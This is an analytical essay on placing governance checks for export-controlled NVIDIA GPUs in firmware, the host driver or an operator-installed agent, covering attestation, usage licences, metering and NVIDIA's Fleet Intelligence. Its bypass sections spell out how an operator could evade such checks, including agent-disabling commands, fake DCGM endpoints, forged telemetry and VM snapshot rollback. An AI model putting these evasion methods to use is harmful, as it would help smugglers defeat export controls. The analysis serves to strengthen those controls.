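# Where to run governance checks on a GPU server: signed GPU firmware, the host driver or an operator-installed agent

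## The layers of a GPU server and the checks that could run in them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations at once. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of GPUs in data centres, and the American company NVIDIA designs most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable GPUs to China, but enforcement is weak once a chip has left the seller. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

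A governance check is a technical response to this gap that reports where a chip is, meters its use, or stops it from running without a valid licence. Much of any check is code, even though policy papers usually class such checks as "hardware-enabled mechanisms". A designer therefore has to choose which layer of the server runs that code. It could run in an agent, an ordinary program on the host (the server computer that holds the GPU) that collects data about the GPU and sends it elsewhere. It could also run in the kernel driver, the part of the host's operating system that sets up and manages the GPU, or in GPU firmware, which runs on small processors inside the GPU and is signed by the maker, the company that designs the chip.

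Where a check runs matters because the operator, meaning whoever runs the servers, has full administrator control of the host and usually physical access to it. A check on the operator therefore has to work inside a machine that the operator controls, and the operator has much more control over some layers than others.

### Three checks

In the location check that CNAS describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a short message, a "ping", and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after $t$ milliseconds puts the chip at most $300 \times t/2$ kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres, which rules out China. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, and the chip needs some time to compose a reply, but these delays can only make the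 chip look farther away than it is, by 150 kilometres for each extra millisecond.

All of this fails if another machine answers the ping, so the check uses two standard tools, a digital signature and a nonce. A digital signature is a number computed from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed the message and that not a single bit has changed since. If the private key sits inside the chip and never leaves it, a valid signature shows that the chip itself took part. The operator could still record a signed reply and play it back a month later from a laptop in Kuala Lumpur, after the chip has left. The server therefore puts a nonce, a fresh random number, into every ping and accepts only a signed reply that includes it.

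Usage licensing goes further than reporting. A usage licence is a signed digital file that allows one chip a set amount of use. It is separate from the government export licence under which the seller may have shipped the chip. CNAS describes a licence that the chip uses up as it works; when the authorised amount is gone, the chip slows down or turns off. For example, a cloud company might receive a file for each of its GPUs that is good for 720 hours, or a month of continuous running. The check verifies the signature, confirms that the file names this particular GPU, and subtracts the hours as they pass. A stolen or smuggled GPU gets no new file and stops within the month. CNAS adds that regular renewal also forces users to keep their chips updated, so the chips receive security fixes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)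 treats licensing as a tool for scenarios in which the risks of AI warrant it, or for dealing with less trusted actors.

Metering is the measurement of how much computing a chip has done. Licences need it, but it can also be used only for reporting. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators rely on developers' own figures for such thresholds. A meter on each chip could supply independent figures. One chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 790 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand of them would take 29 days. Somebody therefore has to add up readings from many chips and work out which chips were used in the same training run.

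NVIDIA's H100 GPU already has some of what such a meter needs. Ansari, drawing on an analysis by the research organisation RAND, lists its existing counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Because these counters already exist, Ansari rates using them as the cheapest of three designs for an on-chip meter. But NVIDIA built them for debugging and firmware interfaces expose them, so Ansari also rates this design as the weakest against an operator who wants to cheat.

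### One job, from the application down to the silicon

Every AI job passes through the same stack of layers on its way to the GPU. For NVIDIA's data-centre products the stack looks like this, from top to bottom:

| Layer | Who writes it | Where it is stored | What the operator can put in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The operator or a customer | Host disk | Anything |
| GPU libraries | NVIDIA, largely as closed binaries | Host disk | Anything that still works with the rest |
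| Kernel driver | NVIDIA, as published source code; also Linux developers | Host disk | A modified or different driver |
| Runtime firmware | NVIDIA | Host disk; the driver loads it onto the GPU | Only another version with NVIDIA's signature |
| Boot firmware | NVIDIA | A memory chip on the GPU board | Only another version with NVIDIA's signature |
| Silicon | NVIDIA | Read-only memory and fuses inside the GPU | Nothing |

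One step in training a language model is the multiplication of two large matrices. A researcher's program, typically in Python, requests it through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs. NVIDIA's list of the driver's components includes a compiler that produces machine code for the GPU, the CUDA library itself, and a management library for monitoring. Programs on the host use the management library to read telemetry on power, temperature, utilisation and errors. An agent also runs at this level. NVIDIA offers one as part of its Fleet Intelligence service, which streams telemetry from the host to the cloud.

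An administrator can defeat any check at this level. Closed source code doesn't prevent this, because an administrator can load a modified library in front of a closed one without reading the original's code. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), security researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, preloaded altered libraries to observe the closed CUDA software as part of their research into how NVIDIA's GPUs protect data.

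The kernel driver sits below the libraries. Ordinary programs have no direct access to hardware, so the driver sets up the GPU's memory and the channels through which commands reach it. On Linux it consists of several modules, of which nvidia.ko gives the other components low-level access to the GPU. NVIDIA publishes the modules' source code with every release, as its driver guide explains under *Kernel Modules*, and gives instructions for building them. An operator can therefore modify the driver with some programming and no reverse engineering. NVIDIA still ships an older closed version, but GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later run only with the open one. (The generations that matter most here are Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell, from oldest to newest. The H100 is a Hopper chip.) Linux developers also maintain a separate driver for the same hardware, Nouveau, and are writing its successor.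 *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers*, in the Linux kernel documentation, introduces the new driver.

NVIDIA requires the libraries, kernel driver and firmware to come from the same release, which limits how operators can mix versions. An operator who wants an old kernel driver must also use the libraries and firmware from that release.

The next layer is on the GPU itself. Newer NVIDIA GPUs contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that handles initialisation and management. According to an NVIDIA note to Linux developers, quoted in the Phoronix article *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, one part of the driver runs on the host's processor and the other on the GSP. The host part sends requests to the GSP part. Gu and colleagues intercepted this traffic on an H100 and decoded 1,588 types of command. The GPU's main arithmetic units, not the GSP, do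 the matrix multiplication. The GSP's code, called the runtime firmware, manages the GPU while the job runs, so it is a natural place for a meter or a licence check.

The runtime firmware is stored as files in a folder on the host's disk, according to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* of NVIDIA's driver manual. The operator can edit, corrupt or delete these files, but cannot make the GPU run an edited copy, because secure boot, a start-up procedure, refuses firmware without a valid signature from the maker. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) add in an NVIDIA white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that hardware mechanisms prevent any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

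Signatures don't expire on their own, though, so a firmware version with a security hole still has a valid signature after NVIDIA fixes the hole in the next version. With rollback protection, the chip rejects any version older than a recorded minimum, which can be raised but not lowered, for instance because it is stored by burning tiny fuses. The same white paper lists software rollback among the attacks the security design must withstand.

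The manual also documents a driver setting that disables the GSP firmware, which would prevent a check in that firmware from running. The setting appears to belong to the older closed driver, which does not support Blackwell, so it should matter less on recent hardware.

The next layer down is boot firmware, signed code that runs when the GPU starts. It is part of the video BIOS (VBIOS) and is stored in a memory chip on the GPU board. On Ampere GPUs, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the Linux kernel documentation, a program from this chip verifies and loads code for the GPU's other small processors after each reset, and parts of that work finish before the host's driver loads. An administrator can rewrite the chip with ordinary tools, but again only contents signed by NVIDIA will run.

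NVIDIA GPUs verify firmware on security microcontrollers, small processors that run signed firmware separately from the host. On Ampere the main one is SEC2, the "security engine". *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, from the kernel documentation, describes its part in starting the GSP. Hopper and Blackwell have a newer one, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, from the same documentation, calls it the GPU's internal root of trust. The FSP starts from unchangeable memory inside the chip as soon as the GPU gets power, and it begins a chain in which each piece of firmware verifies the next, down to the GSP's firmware. The host's driver only tells the FSP where the firmware files are in memory.

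NVIDIA leaves the precise functions of the FSP and SEC2 largely undocumented, and public accounts of them differ. The kernel developers write that SEC2 plays no part in starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Gu and colleagues read NVIDIA's driver code and found that from Blackwell onwards SEC2 can start the GSP as well. They also found an NVIDIA talk that attributes the GPU's signed reports about itself to the FSP, and NVIDIA patents that attribute them to SEC2. This uncertainty is tolerable for a governance check, because both processors are inside the GPU and the operator can't write code for either. But outsiders judging a check in firmware will have to rely partly on inference.

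The lowest layer is the silicon. It contains the read-only memory from which the security processors start and a private key unique to each GPU, which NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture. Nobody, including NVIDIA, can change this layer after the chip leaves the factory, so a mistake in it stays for the life of the chip.

That key makes attestation possible. Attestation is a statement, signed with a key inside the GPU, that identifies the GPU and the firmware it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes its purpose as letting a remote party verify what is running before trusting it. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives its signing key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, which are short digital fingerprints of the code. The verifier traces the key through a chain of certificates to NVIDIA, then compares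 the measurements in the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The verifier also checks for replays, and *GPU Claims*, in NVIDIA's documentation, lists a result for whether the nonce in the report matches the one sent to the GPU.

### Three levels of adversary

How well these checks hold up depends on what the operator is prepared to do to the machine. At the first level, the operator uses only administrator rights. These are enough to remove programs, rebuild the driver, block or reroute network traffic, reset the GPU, and install any firmware that has a valid signature. The operator can do much of this even without the main operating system, through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Once one engineer has written a script that defeats a check, the operator can run it on ten thousand servers as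 easily as on one.

At the second level, the operator also opens the hardware and works on the circuit board, but leaves the GPU's own package intact. An engineer can attach a programming device to the memory chip that holds the boot firmware, record the traffic between host and GPU, or briefly disturb the supply voltage in the hope that a processor skips the instruction that would reject a bad signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe analysers for the connection between host and GPU as common throughout the industry, and they include "basic physical attacks" such as this eavesdropping among the threats NVIDIA's protections should withstand. But CNAS warns that, in general, commercial mechanisms are not typically designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The operator's main difficulty is labour, because someone may have to repeat the work on every board.

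The third level of attacker is a state laboratory, which can strip away the chip's packaging, probe its internal wiring and try to read out the keys. NVIDIA puts sophisticated physical attacks outside its security goals, and Gu and colleagues note that such attacks are likely to damage the silicon permanently. A laboratory that extracts a key unique to one GPU can impersonate that GPU. If it instead finds a flaw in code shared by every GPU of that generation, it could compromise all of them, perhaps with methods that an administrator can then use through software alone.

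People disagree about which level a check should meet. O'Gara and colleagues want resistance to tampering by well-resourced actors, potentially up to states. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard and would accept tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, which are designed so that cheating leaves traces. Ansari also sorts adversaries into companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. Sorting them by what they do to the machine is more useful for choosing where to put a check, because a company can hire a hardware engineer, and a government that runs its own data centre may need only administrator rights to get what it wants.

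NVIDIA's security claims, at every level, may not fully apply to governance checks, because the company developed most of these protections for confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server. In that mode the operator is untrusted, while the customer is trusted and has full privileges to configure the GPU from inside an encrypted virtual machine. An operator evading a governance check may well be its own customer, in which case a barrier between the two roles gives no protection. Secure boot and attestation still work fairly well in this situation, but encrypting data between host and GPU helps much less because the operator has legitimate access to one end.

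A check that resists tampering can still do its job poorly if it receives too little information to tell a training run from a weather simulation. We should therefore compare the three placements on both what the operator can bypass and what information the check receives.

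## What it means to bypass a check

An operator bypasses a check by continuing to use the GPU when the check no longer works. If the GPU stops working too, the operator has gained nothing, so that doesn't count as a bypass.

Suppose a rule requires a GPU to stop working after 30 days without approval. Each approval is a short signed message from a regulator that names one GPU and starts a new 30-day count. If the GPU is still working on day 31 without a new approval, the operator has bypassed the rule.

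Some tricks defeat the regulator without bypassing the check. A smuggler could lie on the application form, or an operator could save up a year's worth of approvals and use them after the regulator stops issuing new ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) lists such stockpiling among the attacks on a licensing scheme. In both cases the check works as designed, so moving it to another layer wouldn't help. The regulator has to issue approvals more carefully instead.

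### The four jobs of a check

A check can do up to four things: observe something about the GPU, decide whether the rule allows it, enforce the decision, and report to someone outside. For example, a meter that a regulator uses only for statistics enforces nothing, and a licence check on a GPU with no network connection may never report anything. O'Gara and colleagues similarly divide licensing into a meter, a licence and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip.

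Each job can sit in a different layer, or outside the server altogether. Here is one possible design for the 30-day rule:

| Job | What it involves | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Count the time since the last approval | GPU firmware |
| Report | Send the signed count to the regulator | Agent |
| Decide | Compare the count with 30 days | Regulator's server |
| Enforce | Stop giving the GPU work | Kernel driver |

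The driver is the weak point of this design because the operator can delete the lines of code that stop the GPU. The GPU then keeps running even if the count was accurate and the decision was correct.

Moving enforcement into firmware solves that problem, but even firmware that both decides and enforces can be bypassed if it takes the date from the host, because the operator can set the host's clock back. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for designers of attestation systems, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn that many protected environments have access only to an outside clock, which they can't trust. Petrie would count the GPU's own clock cycles instead. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 30 days is about $4.4 \times 10^{15}$ cycles. This measures running time, though, so a 30-day approval would last 60 calendar days on a GPU that runs for half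 of each day.

If even one of a check's jobs depends on the host, the operator may be able to defeat the whole check there, even if the rest of it runs in firmware.

### Six forms of bypass

The most direct way to bypass a check is to leave it out. The operator deletes the agent, or builds the driver without the 30-day code, so nothing counts the days. Sometimes the operator can leave the check in place and use the GPU in a way that never triggers it. Petrie raises this possibility for firmware checks too, and suggests tying them to operations that must happen often and are difficult to disable.

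Alternatively, the operator can leave the check in place and feed it false inputs. To get around the 30-day rule, the operator could set the clock back every month. Presenting an old approval as a new one also works, unless the check keeps a record of accepted approvals that the operator can't erase. Usage checks are similarly vulnerable because their inputs include telemetry. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out that a corrupted host controls the GPU driver, which reads the telemetry and also sets the GPU's clock speed and power limits. If the driver reports a false reading, signing it afterwards doesn't correct it.

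The operator can also tamper with the check's output. For example, the check may count to 30 correctly and issue a "stop" command, only for a modified driver to discard it. Or the check may report that the GPU is running on day 31, and the operator changes "running" to "switched off" before sending the report. An encrypted connection to the regulator doesn't protect the report if the operator controls the software that sends it. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) makes this point about protected hardware that communicates through drivers on a device its user controls. A signature made inside the GPU does protect the report, as long as the operator can't get the key.

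Withholding messages is easier still, because the operator doesn't have to read or forge them. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) doesn't try to defend against this, on the grounds that blocking is trivial for anyone who controls the whole host. What the operator gains depends on what the GPU does by default. If it runs until it receives a "stop" message, blocking that message is a complete bypass. Under the 30-day rule the GPU stops unless an approval arrives, so blocking approvals only stops the operator's own GPU. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog with the same default, meant to rescue machines from malware that blocks updates. It is a timer that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh confirmation that the system is healthy.

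A fifth way to bypass the check is to keep older firmware. If the maker adds the 30-day rule in a new release, the operator can stay on the previous one. Rollback protection stops a GPU from returning to older firmware once someone has raised its minimum version, but it doesn't affect a GPU that never received the new release. Petrie therefore wants the factory to raise the minimum version on new chips, and owners of older chips to raise it themselves and prove through attestation that they have. Operators could avoid every later security fix in the same way.

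Finally, the operator can have another machine answer the check. Suppose the regulator renews approvals only for GPUs that report from a permitted country. The operator can keep one machine there and have it answer for GPUs elsewhere. If a report identifies its GPU only by a serial number in a text field, a single laptop can answer for ten thousand GPUs. If each GPU signs its reports with its own key, the operator has to extract that key first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue for location checks on the chip. The report must also describe the right machine. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a verifier might otherwise accept a genuine report from a different, more trustworthy environment.

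### Silent and noticed bypasses

If an operator deletes the agent, its reports stop and the regulator can notice. But if the operator also writes a script that sends plausible reports in the agent's place, the regulator may not notice. A bypass is silent if everything the regulator receives is consistent with a GPU that obeys the rule.

Missing reports are harder to interpret than wrong ones. Suppose 1% of a fleet of 10,000 GPUs is offline on a typical day because of failed parts, maintenance or network faults. The regulator then has 100 missing reports to explain, and may not notice if the operator hides ten more GPUs. The regulator can limit this by treating any long enough gap in reporting as a violation, whatever its cause, but then some honest operators will be in violation because their equipment broke.

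Detecting a bypass helps only if the operator cares about the consequences. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three settings, following earlier work. Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. Covertly adversarial attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught, while openly adversarial attackers spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. Detection can deter the first two groups, but a check has to stop the GPU itself to work against an openly adversarial operator.

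Some consequences of bypassing a check come from outside the machine. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join NVIDIA's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. A cloud company that hopes to buy more GPUs has a lot to lose if it forfeits that status, but a smuggler who bought through a shell company never had it.

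The other option is to enforce the consequence inside the machine. Under the 30-day rule, a regulator who notices something suspicious can refuse the next approval, and the GPU stops within the month. But this works only if the operator can't change the code that stops the GPU. Otherwise the GPU keeps running after the refusal, and the bypass has no consequences even though the regulator noticed it.

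### The host-control argument

The main argument against putting a check on the host is short:

1. The operator decides what code runs on the host's processor.
2. A check in an agent or in the kernel driver is code that runs on the host's processor.
3. Therefore, the operator can change the check.

O'Gara and colleagues have a similar worry about cluster-management software, which already gives operators detailed information about their GPUs. They doubt that it could enforce restrictions without giving operators easy ways to bypass them.

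The argument shows only that the operator can change the check. To bypass it, the operator also needs the GPU to keep working with the changed code. This is a safe assumption for now, since operators can already build NVIDIA's driver themselves. A future GPU could reject unapproved drivers, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms for AI chips as still largely policy proposals. Such a GPU would also be doing the enforcement itself, so the check would no longer be purely on the host.

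An agent or driver check runs on the host's processor by definition, but this premise covers only the jobs that the agent or driver does. If the GPU's firmware observes, decides and enforces, and the agent merely carries signed messages between the GPU and the regulator, the operator can still change the agent but gains little. Altered messages fail signature verification, and the GPU stops if approvals don't arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes this idea furthest, with thousands of security blocks spread throughout the chip. The chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and the host would only have to pass them on. The argument doesn't apply to designs like this because they move the important jobs off the host, so they don't show that the host is a good place for a check.

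There are more serious objections to the premise that the operator decides what runs on the host.

### Secure boot and measured boot on the host

Host computers can have secure boot too. The motherboard's firmware refuses to start an operating system without a trusted signature, and the operating system can refuse unsigned drivers. If the 30-day rule is in a signed driver, the operator apparently can't remove it.

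However, the owner of an ordinary server can usually switch secure boot off or register their own signing keys. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which is about running programs safely on strangers' machines, assumes that whoever holds the machine controls its firmware settings. Secure boot on such a server protects the operator against intruders, but a regulator can't rely on it to constrain the operator.

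A server could instead accept only software signed with the maker's or the regulator's keys, with no way to turn this restriction off, much like a games console. The operator would then no longer decide what runs on the host, which would defeat the argument, at least for an operator who has only administrator rights and can't find a security hole in the signed code. But the lock is on the host, so an operator willing to open the case can move the GPU to an ordinary server and install a driver without the 30-day rule. Preventing this would again require enforcement in firmware, to stop the GPU from working in unlocked hosts.

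Measured boot, by contrast, records which code starts but doesn't block any of it. Each piece of start-up code takes a digital fingerprint, or measurement, of the next piece before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The kernel could in turn measure an application such as an agent. A remote party can check these measurements through attestation, much as it would for GPU firmware.

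Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explained that a computer's owner can always alter its software, but other computers can now detect the change and reject the machine. The host-control argument therefore still holds under measured boot, which only makes a bypass detectable. An operator who removes the 30-day rule from the driver still has a working GPU, but the regulator sees an unfamiliar fingerprint.

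Schoen thought this gave outsiders too much power over people's own computers. A website could turn away visitors who don't use its preferred browser. Linux Journal's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* describes the EFF's remedy, which was to let owners make their machines attest to whatever values they chose. That might well be good for the owner of a home computer, but it would defeat a governance check, because the operator could run the modified driver and attest to the original one.

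Even without an override, the regulator has to know that the attested host is the one that contains the GPU. An operator could keep one unmodified server to respond to attestation requests while the GPUs run in modified servers.

### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines probably provide the best objection to the host-control argument. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that even the host's administrator can't read or change what is inside. The processor also signs a report of the software the virtual machine started with. If the regulator approves a virtual machine that contains the GPU driver and the 30-day rule, the operator can't delete the rule while that virtual machine runs, even though the rule is ordinary code on the host's processor.

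But the operator still decides whether to run this virtual machine, and can instead connect the GPU to an ordinary one and install a driver without the rule. If the regulator expects regular reports from the approved virtual machine, it can notice the bypass when reports are missing, but the GPU keeps working.

The operator also has some power over the approved virtual machine. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) assumes that the host can pause or end the virtual machine and suppress its messages, and doesn't try to guarantee that the machine stays available. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* adds that the host can save a copy of a virtual machine and run it again later. If the copy includes the 30-day count, the operator can save it on day 1 and restore it on day 29 to restart the count. The check could avoid this by getting a fresh signed approval from the regulator at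 every start, because the operator can't return the regulator's systems to an earlier state.

Confidential virtual machines do defeat the argument when the operator needs something that only the approved software can obtain. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that releases its machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation. An operator who wants to run that model has to run the approved code. But an operator who trains a new model on their own data doesn't need such a key, and a rule about GPUs has to cover this operator too.

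### Contracts and inspections

A contract doesn't stop an operator who controls the host from bypassing a check, but it will deter some operators. It can require the operator to keep an agent installed and let inspectors in, which makes a bypass more likely to be discovered and the consequences worse if it is.

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical mechanisms that don't exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Ansari agrees that inspections are possible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

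On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would combine the two approaches. It will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, which relies on an agent. The service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites to verify that its products are where they should be.

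Inspections are better at finding missing GPUs than modified software. If inspectors come every 90 days and announce their visits, an operator can remove the 30-day rule, run the GPU for almost 60 days after its approval expires, and restore the original driver the night before the next visit. Surprise visits make this much riskier. If an operator has modified 200 of 10,000 servers and an inspector examines 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one modified server is about $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. With only 20 modified servers, the chance falls to about 18%.

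These figures assume that the inspector can recognise a modified server when examining one. This requires evidence from a part of the machine that the operator can't rewrite, since the operator may also have modified the software that reports the server's state.

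## Agents installed by the operator and the signed reports they carry

The agent in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is an ordinary program that the operator can rewrite, but on recent GPUs it also carries reports signed by the GPU itself. The agent's own data and the signed reports appear in the same dashboard, so an export official who relies on the service needs to know which entries the operator could have made up.

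### From an optional service to a requirement

*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report published in The Standard in December 2025, described software that could indicate which country a chip was in. NVIDIA had demonstrated it privately but not yet released it. NVIDIA's own announcement described an opt-in monitoring service that customers would install themselves. It would help data centres find hot spots, power spikes and failing parts.

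Converge Digest (2026) reported its general release on May 13, 2026, free of charge, for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. (Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.)

Under NVIDIA's November 30 announcement, the service will become mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. NVIDIA described it as a tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had not said when operators must comply, which GPU generations the rule covers, or what happens to operators who decline. By NVIDIA's own count, the service covers 100,000 GPUs, but without a total for all GPUs in the field, nobody outside the company can work out what share that is.

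Some companies will readily accept the requirement if it helps them get GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a vice president of International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia, who would gladly promise to use the tool in return for approval.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that the technology would help detect and prevent smuggling. Huang (2026) also conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company can stop smuggling alone. The agent could well help with detection, but it cannot stop a GPU, so any prevention has to come from operators fearing discovery or NVIDIA refusing to sell them more GPUs.

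### What the agent reads and sends

The agent receives GPU readings through several layers of host software. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a page of the agent's documentation, the readings pass from the GPU to the kernel driver, then the management library, then a monitoring program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), and finally the agent. The agent checks whether each component is healthy and sends the results to NVIDIA's cloud.

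The readings cover each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, and the links between GPUs. The agent also reports the host's details, including its processor, disks, network, operating system and driver version. With the default settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration*, it exports health data every minute, updates its inventory every hour, and runs attestation every 24 hours. Each day, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs would send 1,440 batches of unsigned readings and one signed report per GPU.

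The agent reveals little about what customers compute. NVIDIA says it collects only machine telemetry and state data. It may be able to collect slightly more, because NVIDIA's *Releases* mentions a component called "accelerator-nvidia-processes", which presumably lists the programs that use each GPU. NVIDIA turned this component off by default in version 1.3.0.

NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a cloud company can examine the code before installing the agent next to customers' work. The agent is also read-only and doesn't change the settings of the host or the GPU. It does two of the four jobs of a check, observing and reporting. People who look at the dashboard have to decide what to do, and the agent doesn't enforce their decision.

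The dashboard also groups servers by location, but the operator supplies this information. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a newly enrolled server has no "compute zone" until the user assigns one. A zone might represent a data centre, a state or a country. An administrator can also enter the zone in the enrolment command, and NVIDIA's *Usage* describes it as optional metadata that the agent keeps in its local records. An operator could therefore assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called "Kuala Lumpur".

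That was harmless while operators used the service only for themselves, since an operator who mislabelled a server would mostly confuse their own staff. For an export audit, though, a compute zone is only the operator's statement of where the server is.

### What the administrator can change

The agent's documentation tells administrators how to turn off or limit almost everything it does:

| Action | Command or setting | Effect |
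|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | `systemctl stop fleetintd` | Reports end until the agent starts again |
| Unenroll the server | `fleetint unenroll` | The agent deletes its credentials and the addresses of NVIDIA's service |
| Uninstall the agent | `dnf remove fleetint` | Reports end |
| Turn off attestation | `FLEETINT_ATTESTATION_ENABLED` | Telemetry continues without signed reports |
| Select components | `--components` | The agent omits, for example, power and utilisation |
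| Report less often | `FLEETINT_COLLECT_INTERVAL` | Up to 24 hours pass between exports |
| Use a proxy | `HTTPS_PROXY` | Reports reach NVIDIA through another machine |

These are normal features of monitoring software, and operators have honest reasons to use them. For example, a company with strict network rules may need a proxy. NVIDIA could forbid some of these features in its terms for neoclouds, but the software would still allow them.

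Faking reports would take an operator a little more work than withholding them. The agent has a setting for the address where it looks for DCGM. An operator could write a program that imitates DCGM and enter that program's address instead, without modifying any of NVIDIA's code. The agent would then report whatever the program supplied.

The operator could also send false readings without running the agent. At enrolment, the agent exchanges a token from the customer's account for credentials, which it stores on the host, where an administrator can read them. It exports its readings in OpenTelemetry, a public format, according to the agent's introductory notes from NVIDIA (2026). A script with these credentials could probably send readings for a server that is switched off or in another country. NVIDIA might notice a crude forgery, such as a temperature that never changes, but an operator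 with thousands of real GPUs could copy genuine readings from them.

Customers can choose how long the service keeps their data, with a default of 365 days, so older records may be missing by the time of an audit. They can also download the inventory report as a CSV file, which anyone can edit. An auditor should therefore get the records directly from NVIDIA, although this would not catch readings that were false when they arrived.

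NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a software package that the operator installs on the host. The hardware contributes only the signed reports, which the agent collects through attestation, and NVIDIA said when announcing the package that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. Press accounts can give the impression that the tracking happens in the hardware. For example, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a tool that shows where each GPU is.

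### How the agent attests a GPU

Attestation on the server in Kuala Lumpur works like this:

1. The agent requests a nonce from NVIDIA's service.
2. NVIDIA's attestation software on the host asks the GPU for a report that includes this nonce. To collect the report it uses a library called Corelib, which NVIDIA offers for GPUs outside confidential-computing mode.
3. The GPU puts the nonce and the measurements of its firmware into the report and signs it with its private key.
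4. The host sends the report, along with the certificates for the GPU's key, to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
5. NRAS verifies the signature and traces the certificates to NVIDIA. It then compares the measurements with a reference integrity manifest, a signed list of the values that genuine firmware should produce.
6. NRAS returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows it in the dashboard.

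NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds the boot firmware. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one service that hosts them and another that reports whether the certificate behind a manifest is still valid. If NVIDIA revoked the manifest for a firmware version with a security hole, GPUs with that version should stop passing the check. This would reveal operators who deliberately stay on old firmware, but the GPUs would keep working.

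An operator has few ways to interfere with this exchange. The signature and the nonce rule out altered and replayed reports, and editing the agent doesn't change the result, because NRAS returns the result to NVIDIA's own service. But the operator can always prevent the exchange, for instance by turning attestation off.

A government could repeat most of step 5 itself. The attestation tool in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* verifies reports locally by default, although it still needs reference values from NVIDIA. Using another company's service doesn't necessarily give an independent result. Intel's attestation service, for example, forwards GPU evidence to NRAS and returns the result.

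### What a pass proves

A pass shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with a particular key answered a recent nonce, and that its firmware matched NVIDIA's reference values. In an audit, an operator who claims to have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs has to produce valid signatures from 10,000 different keys. If the operator has sold 500 of the GPUs to a buyer who won't cooperate, those 500 signatures will be missing.

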